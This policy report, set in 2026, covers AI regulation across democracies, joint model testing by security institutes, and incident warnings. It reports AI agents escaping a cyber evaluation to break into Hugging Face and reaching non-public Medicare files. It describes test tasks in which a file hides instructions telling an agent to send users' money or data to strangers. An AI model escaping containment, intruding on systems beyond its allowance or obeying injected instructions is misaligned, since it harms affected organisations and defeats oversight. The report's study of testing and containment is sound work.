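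How much regulation burdens a developer depends on the rule, and the example of carmakers is a weak guide. A developer can publish a safety framework without delaying a launch, but a compulsory three-month wait would last for most of the time models take to double the length of cyber tasks they can complete, by AISI's February estimate. Abiri also claims that investment flows towards regulated markets, but most AI computing power has gone to the United States, which has no comprehensive federal AI law. Cheap capital and existing technology companies explain much of that.

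If Abiri is right that good rules cost little, racing to deregulate is a mistake that each government can correct without an agreement. In the earlier example, a rule that costs 1 instead of 3 is worth keeping whatever other countries do. Governments need to coordinate when a rule is expensive for the country that adopts it and much of the benefit goes to others.

Several governments have loosened or postponed AI rules. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in 2025. The EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information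 Center (EPIC) as saying the replacement removed many safety and testing requirements. In early 2026, the Atlantic Council said allies were shifting their attention from new regulation to economic growth.

Rules for frontier models have mostly become stricter since then. The EU's delay did not cover general-purpose models. New York will require developers to report serious incidents sooner than California does, and Illinois will add audits. In Congress, the original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting obligations on developers. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote it, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws.

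Even the stricter laws became milder before adoption. California's legislators cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million before passing it. The amended bill published by the New York State Senate replaces the state's first version of the RAISE Act with one that matches California's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. Domestic lobbying could explain these changes just as well as competition between governments. To establish that governments are racing to loosen their rules, we would need evidence that legislators weakened a rule because another jurisdiction had a weaker one. The Trump administration has cited competition with China as a reason for looser rules, but among democracies the evidence mostly points to pressure from Washington.

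### Duplicated work

A developer that sells one model in several places may have to describe the same risks in a different format for each government and meet different deadlines. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* suggests that companies may design their procedures to meet the New York standard. A company that meets the shorter deadline also meets the longer one, so this difference adds little work.

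Contradictory rules are more expensive. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American technology trade group, gives the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data needed to do so. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his argument that such requirements weigh most on small businesses. That is less true of frontier safety laws, because California and New York reserve most duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York also lets developers publish the required information in a system card, the technical report that many already release with a new model.

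The industry's best-known cost estimate does not isolate the cost of separate rules for frontier models. The chief economist of CCIA, a tech trade group, calculated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on CCIA's own assumptions. The analysis counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, which cover all kinds of AI.

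For security, staff time may matter more than money. If complying with each of five regimes took ten full-time specialists, at a hypothetical cost of $300,000 each, the developer in the earlier example would spend $15 million a year, or about 0.04 per cent of its revenue. But it would have 50 fewer people to test models and guard their weights. If one set of tests satisfied all five governments, most of those people could return to that work.

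### Delayed release in stricter markets

A company may launch later in a strict market because it needs time to comply or is unsure what the law requires. This has happened with several AI products in Europe. Google opened its Bard chatbot to users in some 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after the Irish data protection authority raised questions. In 2024 Apple held back its AI features from European iPhones, citing the EU's competition rules, and released them the following spring.

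These delays came from privacy and competition law. Examples of frontier models that arrived late in Europe because of the AI Act's safety rules are much harder to find. Claude Fable 5 launched publicly in June 2026, when the duties for general-purpose models already applied, although the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. Europeans' longest waits for strong cyber models that year came from American decisions, such as the June order and the developers' choice of a few early partners. The Act could still cause delays now that the Commission can issue fines.

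How much a delay harms security depends on what the model can do. If European defenders received each new model two months late, the longest cyber tasks their model could complete would be only about three-quarters as long as the newest model's, at the rate of progress AISI estimated in February. Attackers might avoid the wait by using a front company elsewhere. But if testers elsewhere found a dangerous flaw during those two months, Europeans would get a repaired model. A delay therefore helps most when a model's safeguards are weak, and does the most harm when the safeguards work and defenders need the model.

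### What governments can learn from different rules

Different rules also let governments see what works before they commit. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, calls the American states "laboratories of democracy". If audits in Illinois catch problems that California's published reports miss, California can require audits too. If the audits cost a lot and find little, other states can skip them.

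Having different rules is valuable because nobody yet knows which are best. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work, while those that wait for strong evidence may act too late. When several governments try different measures, some can wait while others produce the evidence. Fiefia objects on related grounds to a proposed federal law that would override state rules for three years, a period he calls "a lifetime in AI".

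Comparing states with different laws is a poor way to learn which rules make frontier models safer. Researchers can compare accidents in California and Texas when their speed limits differ, because drivers obey the local limit. But a developer that follows New York's deadlines and Illinois' audit rules for all its customers makes its model equally safe in every state, so comparing the states wouldn't show which law helped. Researchers would have to compare developers before and after a rule took effect, or those above and below the revenue threshold, and there are very few developers to compare.

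IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that incident reports and internal risk assessments sent to New York are exempt from public disclosure. From 2028, the state will publish anonymised totals once a year. The exemption protects companies' secrets and may encourage candid reports, but legislators in other countries will learn little from the totals about why a safeguard failed.

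### How EU rules spread abroad

If one large market has strict rules, a company may follow them everywhere because separate versions of a product would cost more. This may protect people in countries with looser rules, though it also makes it harder to compare how well different rules work. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, after cases in which European rules on privacy, chemicals and food became the standard for companies worldwide.

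Frontier models suit this mechanism in some ways. Training is so expensive that a developer is unlikely to train a separate model for Europe. If it tests whether the model can help someone make biological weapons to satisfy the AI Office, Canadians also benefit from whatever it fixes. Better security for the weights also protects every country, as long as the developer applies it to all copies. But other measures are easy to confine to one region. A developer can label AI-generated images only for European users, or switch on an extra safeguard only for requests from Europe.

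It is hard to tell how much the EU has already changed developers' behaviour. Most of the leading American companies signed the code of practice, and several signatories now publish similar safety documents worldwide. But at the Seoul summit in May 2024, more than a year before the EU's duties applied, many of them had already promised to publish such frameworks, and California now requires such frameworks too. The EU's influence would be clearer if a developer adopted a practice only after the Commission demanded it, and then applied it to all its customers.

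European rules can also spread when other governments copy them, but in Japan, Canada and the United States, the Brussels effect on frontier AI has so far depended more on companies than on legislators. Japan chose guidance without fines, Canada has not revived its bill, and the American state laws focus on disclosure.

### The trade dispute over EU digital rules

The US government objects to European rules that change how American companies do business worldwide. It objects mainly to the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest technology companies can favour their own services, and the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle content. American officials regard both laws as discriminatory because most of the companies affected are American. According to Mondaq's *The EU’s Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations*,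 three companies received €3.65 billion in fines under the Digital Markets Act in 2025. Mondaq also estimates that complying with the two laws costs American companies up to $50 billion a year, a figure that assumes they spend 2 per cent of their global revenue on compliance.

The United States has used tariffs to press the EU to relax its digital rules. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the United States would lower its 50 per cent tariffs on steel and aluminium only if the EU did so. In October 2026 the European Commission told member states that the American government had repeated the warning about steel, according to a POLITICO report quoted by Penfrat (2026). When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google that summer, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. He also threatened tariffs of up to 100 per cent on European countries that introduced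 new digital taxes.

The European Commission says its legislation is not negotiable. In WAM's *European Commission vows response to any new tariffs* (2026), a spokesperson asserts that the EU and its members have a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on their territory, and promises a swift response to tariffs. The Commission argues that the laws apply to any company of sufficient size, and that a government that traded them away under threat would invite more threats. The American side can fairly reply that the EU's "tech sovereignty" proposals favour European suppliers for some public contracts, so EU digital policy is not only about protecting consumers.

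The EU and the United States kept talking about AI during the dispute. In late June the Commission's Roberto Viola, who had just signed the Pax Silica declaration, led a delegation to Washington to discuss a possible technology dialogue. mitk.am's *Բրյուսելը հակադարձում է Թրամփի տեխնոլոգիական սպառնալիքներին* (2026) reports that the planned subjects included AI, cyber security, chips and digital trade. The State Department called for "deregulation and cooperation" on AI and chips. A Commission spokesman said the EU was a reliable partner, not a security risk, and did not rule out raising the issue of foreign access to American models.

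Negotiating all these subjects together gives each side more to trade, but a dispute over Google's app store could then delay an agreement on testing models for cyber capabilities. Such disputes are becoming more likely. Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026) relays a report that EU leaders were open to a fight with Trump over a digital tax. The European Parliament has also added terms to the 2025 trade deal that could let the EU suspend it if the United States does not carry out its side by the end of 2026.

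American pressure could also make the Commission reluctant to enforce the AI Act against American developers. In November, weeks after the warning about steel tariffs, the Commission still asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, including where the EU was affected. It would be much harder for the Commission to impose a large fine or order an American model off the European market under such pressure.

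## Can democracies test models and report incidents together?

Governments that disagree about safety rules can still share test results, which show what a model could do in an attacker's hands, and incident reports, which show what has already gone wrong. This is easier than agreeing on a law, because a government can use an ally's test results without changing its own rules. But it has to trust the results, and warnings have to reach it in time to act on them.

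### The network of institutes

Governments agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to form a network of AI security institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy took part in the Seoul agreement but belong only through the EU, and Taiwan is not a member. The network itself has no power to demand a model from a developer. Its members test models that developers offer them, models that anyone can download and, in the EU's case, models that the law lets it inspect.

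In late 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes that year. The new name describes the joint work fairly well, since the members have mostly studied how to test models and have not tried to judge whether particular models are safe.

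They have published results from three joint testing exercises. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts, and its performance in several languages. The second, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

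The third, in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and use tools to carry out a task. Nine members took part, and the United States did not. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the one on cyber security. For the first strand, the members assembled 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks, and translated them from English into eight languages. In some tasks, the user asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger.

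There were still only three published exercises in November 2026, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). Models changed a great deal in the 16 months after the third. The network is therefore useful for working out methods, but a government that wants to know about the newest model needs another source.

### Would two teams get the same result?

If a British and a Japanese team test the same model and get different results, neither government can safely rely on the other's tests. After the first exercise, the network reported that small differences in method could change the results, as could techniques for making a model run more efficiently. For example, an institute that compresses a model to fit on fewer chips may be testing a slightly weaker version.

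The third exercise was partly meant to remove such differences. Some public tests use a second AI model to imitate the tools an agent calls, so the agent may see a different reply each time. The members instead wrote the tools by hand to keep them consistent across languages. They also had to agree on what counted as a pass. An agent failed if it refused a harmless task, or if it started a harmful task and gave up halfway.

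Two other AI models marked the agents' work, and people then marked it again. The members calculated a discrepancy rate, the share of tasks on which an AI judge and a person disagreed about whether the agent had passed. This rate matters for cooperation because institutes would like to leave most marking to AI, since people are slow and expensive. But people can also disagree with each other, and Seah and colleagues accept that judging what a task requires is somewhat subjective.

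The design provides weaker evidence on whether two institutes working separately would agree. Singapore ran the main tests on fraud and leaks and sent the other members guides for marking the results in their own languages, although France and South Korea also ran variations. The cyber strand examined different prompts and bugs in the test machines, both of which could make two teams' scores diverge. A more direct check would be to give two institutes the same model and written instructions, have them run every test without conferring, and compare their scores.

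Two institutes that run the same test on the same model will still sometimes disagree. A model with a 10 per cent chance of completing a simulated attack on a network will fail ten times in a row about 35 per cent of the time, so one institute might report that the model can take over a network while another reports that it can't. If each institute makes 50 attempts, its chance of seeing no success falls to about 0.5 per cent, but the tests cost five times as much.

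Secrecy makes disagreements harder to resolve. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that developers usually publish scores, summaries and selected examples, which are not enough for an outsider to rerun a test. AISI and others evaluated Claude Mythos Preview independently, but Anthropic redacted key parts of its risk report and relied heavily on internal methods. As a counterexample, the paper cites a test in which Anthropic used a fixed set of about 100,000 web documents so that others could repeat the test.

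Governments also withhold details that others would need to repeat their tests. Seah and colleagues identify the models they tested only by letters, so a university can't repeat the tests on the same models. The cyber test that President Trump ordered in June 2026 is classified, so an ally whose staff lack the right clearance could not rerun it. Keeping some test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could otherwise train its model on the answers. Institutes could share those questions with one another without publishing them, and regulators would need some such arrangement before they could accept each other's tests in place of their own.

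### Who designs the tests and who runs them

Adan and colleagues reviewed the documents from all three exercises to see what each member did. They distinguish authority over a test's design from control of the computers, data, money and model access the test needs. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya moved from marking answers to writing new tasks on fraud and impersonation, but there is no record that it ran a model in any exercise.

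A government that only contributes tasks may be unable to check a model alone in an emergency. Adan and colleagues argue that independent evaluation requires freedom to choose methods and publish findings, the practical means to run and repeat tests, and an institution that lasts. By that standard, many democracies would still rely on British or Singaporean evaluations. That may be acceptable, since a small country already relies on other countries' crash tests for most of the cars it imports and would get little from repeating them. But these democracies would have a problem if the leading institute lost its funding or its access to models.

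The EU AI Office has more legal power than AISI or CAISI because it can demand access to a closed model. Yet Adan and colleagues give it as their example of a body that runs tests others have designed. It was one of three members that ran the cyber tests in the third exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

That power could give the EU's partners evidence they can't obtain themselves, but it also complicates sharing. A developer may discuss a weakness freely with AISI but consult its lawyers before discussing it with an office that can fine it. The Act also requires the Commission to protect companies' confidential information. The Commission can exchange such information with foreign regulators under a confidentiality arrangement, but AISI and CAISI are not regulators, so it is unclear whether this would cover them.

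### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Two members, AISI and CAISI, have cooperated more closely outside the network's exercises. On 23 July 2026, they published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot, a Chinese company, had released Kimi K3 a week earlier and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Defenders therefore had up to four days to read about the model's cyber capabilities before anyone could download it.

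One of the tests, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far the model gets towards exploiting them. The score covers 16 stages, from reaching the vulnerable code to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the target run any code, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The other test was The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network. The table uses the institutes' results, with the American average on ExploitBench from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

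| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws exploited as far as arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best models |

Kimi K3's score of 32 per cent therefore came entirely from the earlier stages of exploitation. It still did better than GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model for cyber tasks, which scored 24 per cent and reached step 11 on average.

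The testers had disabled the American models' system-level safeguards to see the most those models could do. The public versions have these safeguards on, so the table overstates what an ordinary criminal would get from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack the network. The Chinese model could therefore be more useful to a criminal without access to an unrestricted American model, even though it is weaker.

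The institutes also gave Kimi K3 an overall cyber rating, but the way the model was hosted limited them to a few tests, and the rating is based on ExploitBench alone. The other models' ratings draw on many more tasks in several areas of cyber security. A model that was unusually bad at attacking browsers would therefore look weaker overall than it was, so the institutes gave the rating a wider margin of error.

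One success in ten attempts is also weak evidence of how often the model would succeed, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. It does show that the model can at least sometimes complete the attack on a small, vulnerable network with no defenders, once it has access. AISI planned to run its own narrower cyber tasks on Kimi K3 after the release of the weights, which would reduce the reliance on one benchmark.

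The assessment came about six weeks after the June order cut off British users without any reported consultation, so British and American testers could evidently still work together. It doesn't show that they would agree if they worked separately, because they published one set of scores. It was also politically easy, because neither government had a commercial interest in protecting a Chinese developer or needed to ask the other for a secret about one of the other's companies.

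### Medicare and Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, governments had to deal with incidents that models had already caused, as well as test for what models might do. Warnings about these incidents were shared much less smoothly than test results.

On 18 June an OpenAI agent reached non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August. The Australian government was not informed until 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October.

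At least 44 of those 84 days passed before OpenAI knew. Another 10 to 40 days passed before the government was notified, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. A duty to report within three days of discovery would have shortened the second delay but not the first, which was probably longer.

In the other case, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cyber evaluation in July. On 11 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers around the world share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. The BBC had reported OpenAI's role by 22 July.

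| | Medicare | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 18 June | 11 to 13 July |
| OpenAI learned of its agents' role | August | 20 July |
| Affected side knew of the intrusion | 10 September at the latest | 16 July at the latest |
| Days from the start until the affected side knew | Up to 84 | Up to 5 |

Hugging Face found out sooner because it did not depend on OpenAI to tell it, which supports the case for good domestic monitoring. But Hugging Face could see only that someone had broken in. It needed information from OpenAI to know who was responsible and whether the same agents had reached anyone else.

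Much of the press said the models had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski think this draws attention away from the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They argue that any organisation can practise containment on its own systems, and that regulators have given it too little attention because they focus on the terms of public release. Better containment at OpenAI might have prevented both incidents, which would have helped Australia more than any warning.

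### The steps of a warning

Responding to a containment failure that affects another country takes six steps. Someone has to detect the incident, classify its severity, notify the affected country and share the technical details. That country then has to act, and someone should publish an account so that others can learn from it. If each of the first five steps worked 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, an incident would lead to action only about a third of the time.

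In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that developers' safety policies neglect this kind of preparation. The policies describe how a company will test a model and when it will hold back a release, but not how companies and governments will respond together if prevention fails. He thinks the gap is structural, because preparing for emergencies is a public good that a company would pay for alone. Companies also prefer to keep their plans vague, because a published commitment to shut down a model under certain conditions would limit their choices later.

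Detecting an incident depends mainly on the developer, whose records show what its agents did. Other governments can't inspect those records, and the developer may regard them as trade secrets. A victim can look only at its own network, where an AI agent may be hard to tell from a human intruder or an ordinary program. Requiring developers to log their agents' actions would help, but only if someone at the developer reads the logs.

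AI incidents are hard to classify because there is no accepted scale for them. Nuclear regulators have a seven-level scale, so an official in Tokyo knows roughly what a level 4 accident in France means. Mengesha notes that AI incidents fit such categories badly. For example, a model might copy itself to an outside server and then do nothing. The threshold for reporting is also hard to set. If developers report every failed login attempt by an agent, officials will soon stop reading the reports carefully, but if developers wait for proof of serious harm, the warning will come too late.

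The law is weakest on notifying the affected country. California requires reports within 15 days only for critical safety incidents, and most of the types its law defines involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Reading files without permission would usually not qualify. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and may pass them to other state bodies and the federal government, but the law does not mention foreign governments.

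The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code promise a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cyber security breach. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also provides for incident reports to Korean authorities, even from developers based abroad, according to AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models*.

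Under these laws, developers report to the authorities of the place that passed them. Australia could pass a similar law for developers that serve Australian users without anyone else's agreement. Its privacy law already requires organisations to report serious breaches of the personal data they hold, though they can't report a breach they haven't noticed. But if 30 countries each passed an incident law with its own form and deadline, a developer's staff would spend much of the first days of an emergency filling in forms.

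Even a developer willing to report an incident may not know whom to call. It could try the affected country's cyber security agency, its AI institute, the ministry whose files its agent reached or the police. With a company like Hugging Face, it isn't obvious which states are affected, because it has users around the world. In other fields, governments have settled in advance whom to notify. Under the International Health Regulations, each country has a designated office that must be reachable at all times, and a government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which Swedish monitors detected before Moscow admitted it, governments agreed a convention that requires a state to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them.

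Neither system guarantees candour, and governments have been slow to report outbreaks since the health rules took effect. Both systems also bind states, but a company will usually be the first to know about an AI incident. A similar system for AI would therefore need a domestic law in the developer's country as well as an agreement between governments.

The affected state then needs technical details, such as which accounts the agent used and what it copied. The developer may hesitate to share them for fear of lawsuits or of helping someone repeat the attack. If an intelligence agency is involved, the information may be classified. Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States have long-established channels for sharing secret intelligence, but Japan, South Korea and most EU members have narrower access to American secrets. One solution is to separate the information defenders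 need from how it was discovered. A hospital administrator without a security clearance can often receive a list of addresses and file names, while only a few specialists see the explanation of the model's weakness.

Once a government has the details of an incident, it can check its records, reset passwords and warn the people whose data was exposed. These measures become less useful with time, since many organisations delete old activity logs after a few months. A government may also hesitate to cooperate because it doesn't know what others will do. Mengesha cites experiments in which people had to contribute together to prevent a disaster. When they didn't know where the danger threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted it.

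He proposes a Scenario Response Registry to reduce this uncertainty. A public authority would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would file their plans for responding, including what would make them act. The authority would look for gaps, such as two organisations that each expect the other to shut down a service. It could keep the plans confidential, and give organisations that file good ones easier access to government contracts or public computing.

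One country could try the registry fairly cheaply. Trying it across borders would be harder, because someone would have to decide which country's authority holds the plans, and a developer may not want a foreign government to know what would make it switch off a model. Two governments could start by running one exercise based on the Medicare case and timing each step. Mengesha relies on analogies with other fields and reports no trial of the registry, so the exercise would also provide evidence his argument lacks.

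Publication is the last step in reporting an incident and is easy to postpone. OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, about six weeks after it ended. METR found that roughly 700 agents took part, which would have been hard to establish without OpenAI's help. Publishing sooner might have helped other companies check their own test environments. But an early account can be wrong, and it can reveal a weakness to attackers before others have fixed it.

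### The Paris appeal and the UK-Norway statement

After these incidents, several governments tried to improve testing and warnings. On 22 September, 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, Norway and South Africa, issued a joint statement at the United Nations. They wanted members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crossed a dangerous threshold. The same day, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

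President Macron then hosted a meeting of about 50 participants, in Paris and online, on 9 November. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists leaders from Britain, Japan, Canada and several other countries, the US Treasury Secretary, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

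Its signatories promised to develop a common framework for assessing risks, using the existing work of the institutes' network, and to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format in a shared public repository. They also promised to strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, including loss of control, and to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Developers promised to disclose known risks, let qualified outsiders test their models and maintain ways to shut them down. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

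NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) quotes Macron's claim that he had secured commitments "from everyone", but many of those present did not sign the AI safety declaration. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) gives the Canadian government's list of six signatory states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan as an endorser, but the Canadian list does not. Ten companies signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Hugging Face. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Britain and Australia are not on the Canadian list either.

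The governments with the most authority over frontier developers have not signed, and neither has the one with the most experienced testers. The companies' signatures partly make up for this, because OpenAI doesn't need the US government's permission to promise Canada an early warning. If OpenAI had kept such a promise in August, Australia might have heard about the Medicare incident several weeks sooner.

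Nobody can enforce the promise, however. The call is voluntary, and the French presidency's announcement set no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews (2026). Companies have kept many of the voluntary promises they made in Seoul, so Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, went too far when he told Global News that such commitments will never work without regulators to follow them up. But telling a foreign government about an embarrassing intrusion could hurt a company far more than publishing a safety framework does. A signatory government could give the promises some force by writing them into its contracts with developers.

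At the meeting, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered AISI's expertise and said he would put AI at the forefront of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, wanted more exchanges on assessing risk but stressed that countries could oversee models in different ways.

Three days later, on 12 November, Britain signed a statement with Norway, which is outside both the EU and the institutes' network. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, the two governments undertake to explore cooperation between AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway, on testing and on the capabilities and risks of advanced models. The two countries' cyber security agencies would also take part. The statement also covers computing, defence and research. It creates no legal rights or obligations, and any cooperation depends on available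 resources. Australia and Canada have a similar memorandum, under which their institutes are to exchange information on risks, methods and evaluations, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

The British-Norwegian statement names the bodies that should talk to each other, which removes one obstacle to a warning, but it doesn't mention reporting incidents. If AISI discovered that a model had reached Norwegian government files, it would know whom to call in Oslo but would have no deadline for calling.

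## Which forms of cooperation are proposed, and who should take part?

Governments and researchers have proposed at least seven ways for democracies to cooperate more closely on AI security. The proposals address different failures, so a government can sensibly support one and reject another. For example, a trusted-partner scheme, which would let approved foreign governments or organisations use restricted models, could protect allies from a repeat of the June order but would not address chip smuggling.

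| Proposal | Failure it would fix | Whose consent it needs | How to enforce it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted-partner scheme | Allies lose restricted models without warning | US government and developers | Published rules; the political cost of breaking them | Washington overrides it, or a partner leaks |
| Priority access for defenders | Attackers get strong models before hospitals do | Developers, and Washington if it restricts the model | Contracts | Attackers take over a defender's account |
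| Joint export controls | One country sells what another withholds | Every country with a rival supplier | National licensing and customs | A member sells anyway |
| Mutual recognition of tests | Developers repeat the same test for several regulators | The regulators | Each regulator can stop accepting results | Every country inherits one tester's mistake |
| Market access tied to safety | Governments weaken rules to keep up | Several large markets | Sales bans and fines | Users turn to open-weight models |
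| Joint bargaining by middle powers | Small buyers can't get guarantees alone | The members | Joint contracts | Members accept separate deals |
| Easier subjects first | Governments have lost the habit of working together | Both sides | Little needed | It never reaches the hard subjects |

### The trusted-partner scheme since Evian

G7 leaders met in Evian three days after the order that cut off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, country representatives raised the idea of giving trusted partners access to US models around the opening dinner, mainly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A diplomat said these partners could be countries or companies. When the summit ended on 17 June, President Macron expected progress within weeks. He argued that the United States needed the scheme too,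 since nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any time, according to Japan Today. In their joint statement, the leaders asked officials to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

The United States lifted its order two weeks later, which made the scheme less urgent. In October, Reiners still described the scheme as something the leaders had discussed, and no government appears to have announced one by early December.

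Anthropic was already doing something similar before the order. It let selected organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in health care, power and water, use Mythos to search their own systems for flaws. Allies therefore had a working arrangement with the company, but no promise from the US government that it would not interfere.

That September, according to press reports, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. AISI wrote the same month that no organisation outside the United States had access to a newer model, Mythos 5.1. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was now testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also reports his warning that a country relying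 on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access more widely. But if Britain had to negotiate for access to models its institute routinely tests, an ally without such an institute is in a weaker position.

### Priority access for defenders

A narrower proposal is to give allied defenders access to a new model before the public, and to maintain that access if a government restricts everyone else's. Woodward and Rogoyski would include national cyber security agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and the teams that respond to attacks.

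AISI found that open-weight models lag behind closed models by about four to seven months. A hospital that can use a closed model from the day of its release therefore has about that long to fix its software before anyone can run a comparable model without supervision. If the hospital gets access two months late, it loses about 30 to 50 per cent of that time.

Lori Trahan, the Democratic congresswoman rewriting the FRONTIER Act, wants priority access to AI for the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. She thinks the administration was wrong to withhold Mythos from them, according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. David Wroe of the organisation Good Ancestors agreed that Australia would want to be first in line, but understood why American officials were careful about who got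 such a powerful tool.

The Five Eyes are a convenient starting point because they already share secrets with one another. But limiting cooperation to them would leave out Japan, Germany and the Netherlands, whose banks and factories are closely tied to American ones.

### How a scheme could work

A trusted-partner scheme could turn the assurances that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend into specific rules, though the numbers below are only illustrative.

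The scheme should approve organisations rather than individual users, because checking every user's nationality proved impractical in June. An allied government could nominate 50 organisations, such as its cyber agency, hospital networks and power companies, and vouch for who owns and controls each one. The United States would have 30 days to object and would need to give a reason. The criteria should concern only security. If Washington could also demand a tariff concession, allies would see the scheme as leverage and keep paying for substitutes.

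**Security duties.** The model would stay on the developer's computers, so partners would never hold its weights. Partners would log in with physical security keys, keep records of use for a year, report a suspected breach within 24 hours and submit to an annual audit. They would also have to tell software makers about any flaws they found. Intelligence services would probably resist this because they sometimes keep flaws secret to use in their own operations, so they may need a separate agreement.

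**Notice before withdrawal.** Partners would get 90 days' notice of a planned withdrawal. In an emergency, the United States could suspend access as soon as an official had called the partner government, and it would send written reasons within a day. The suspension would end after seven days unless American officials showed the partner's AI institute evidence for extending it.

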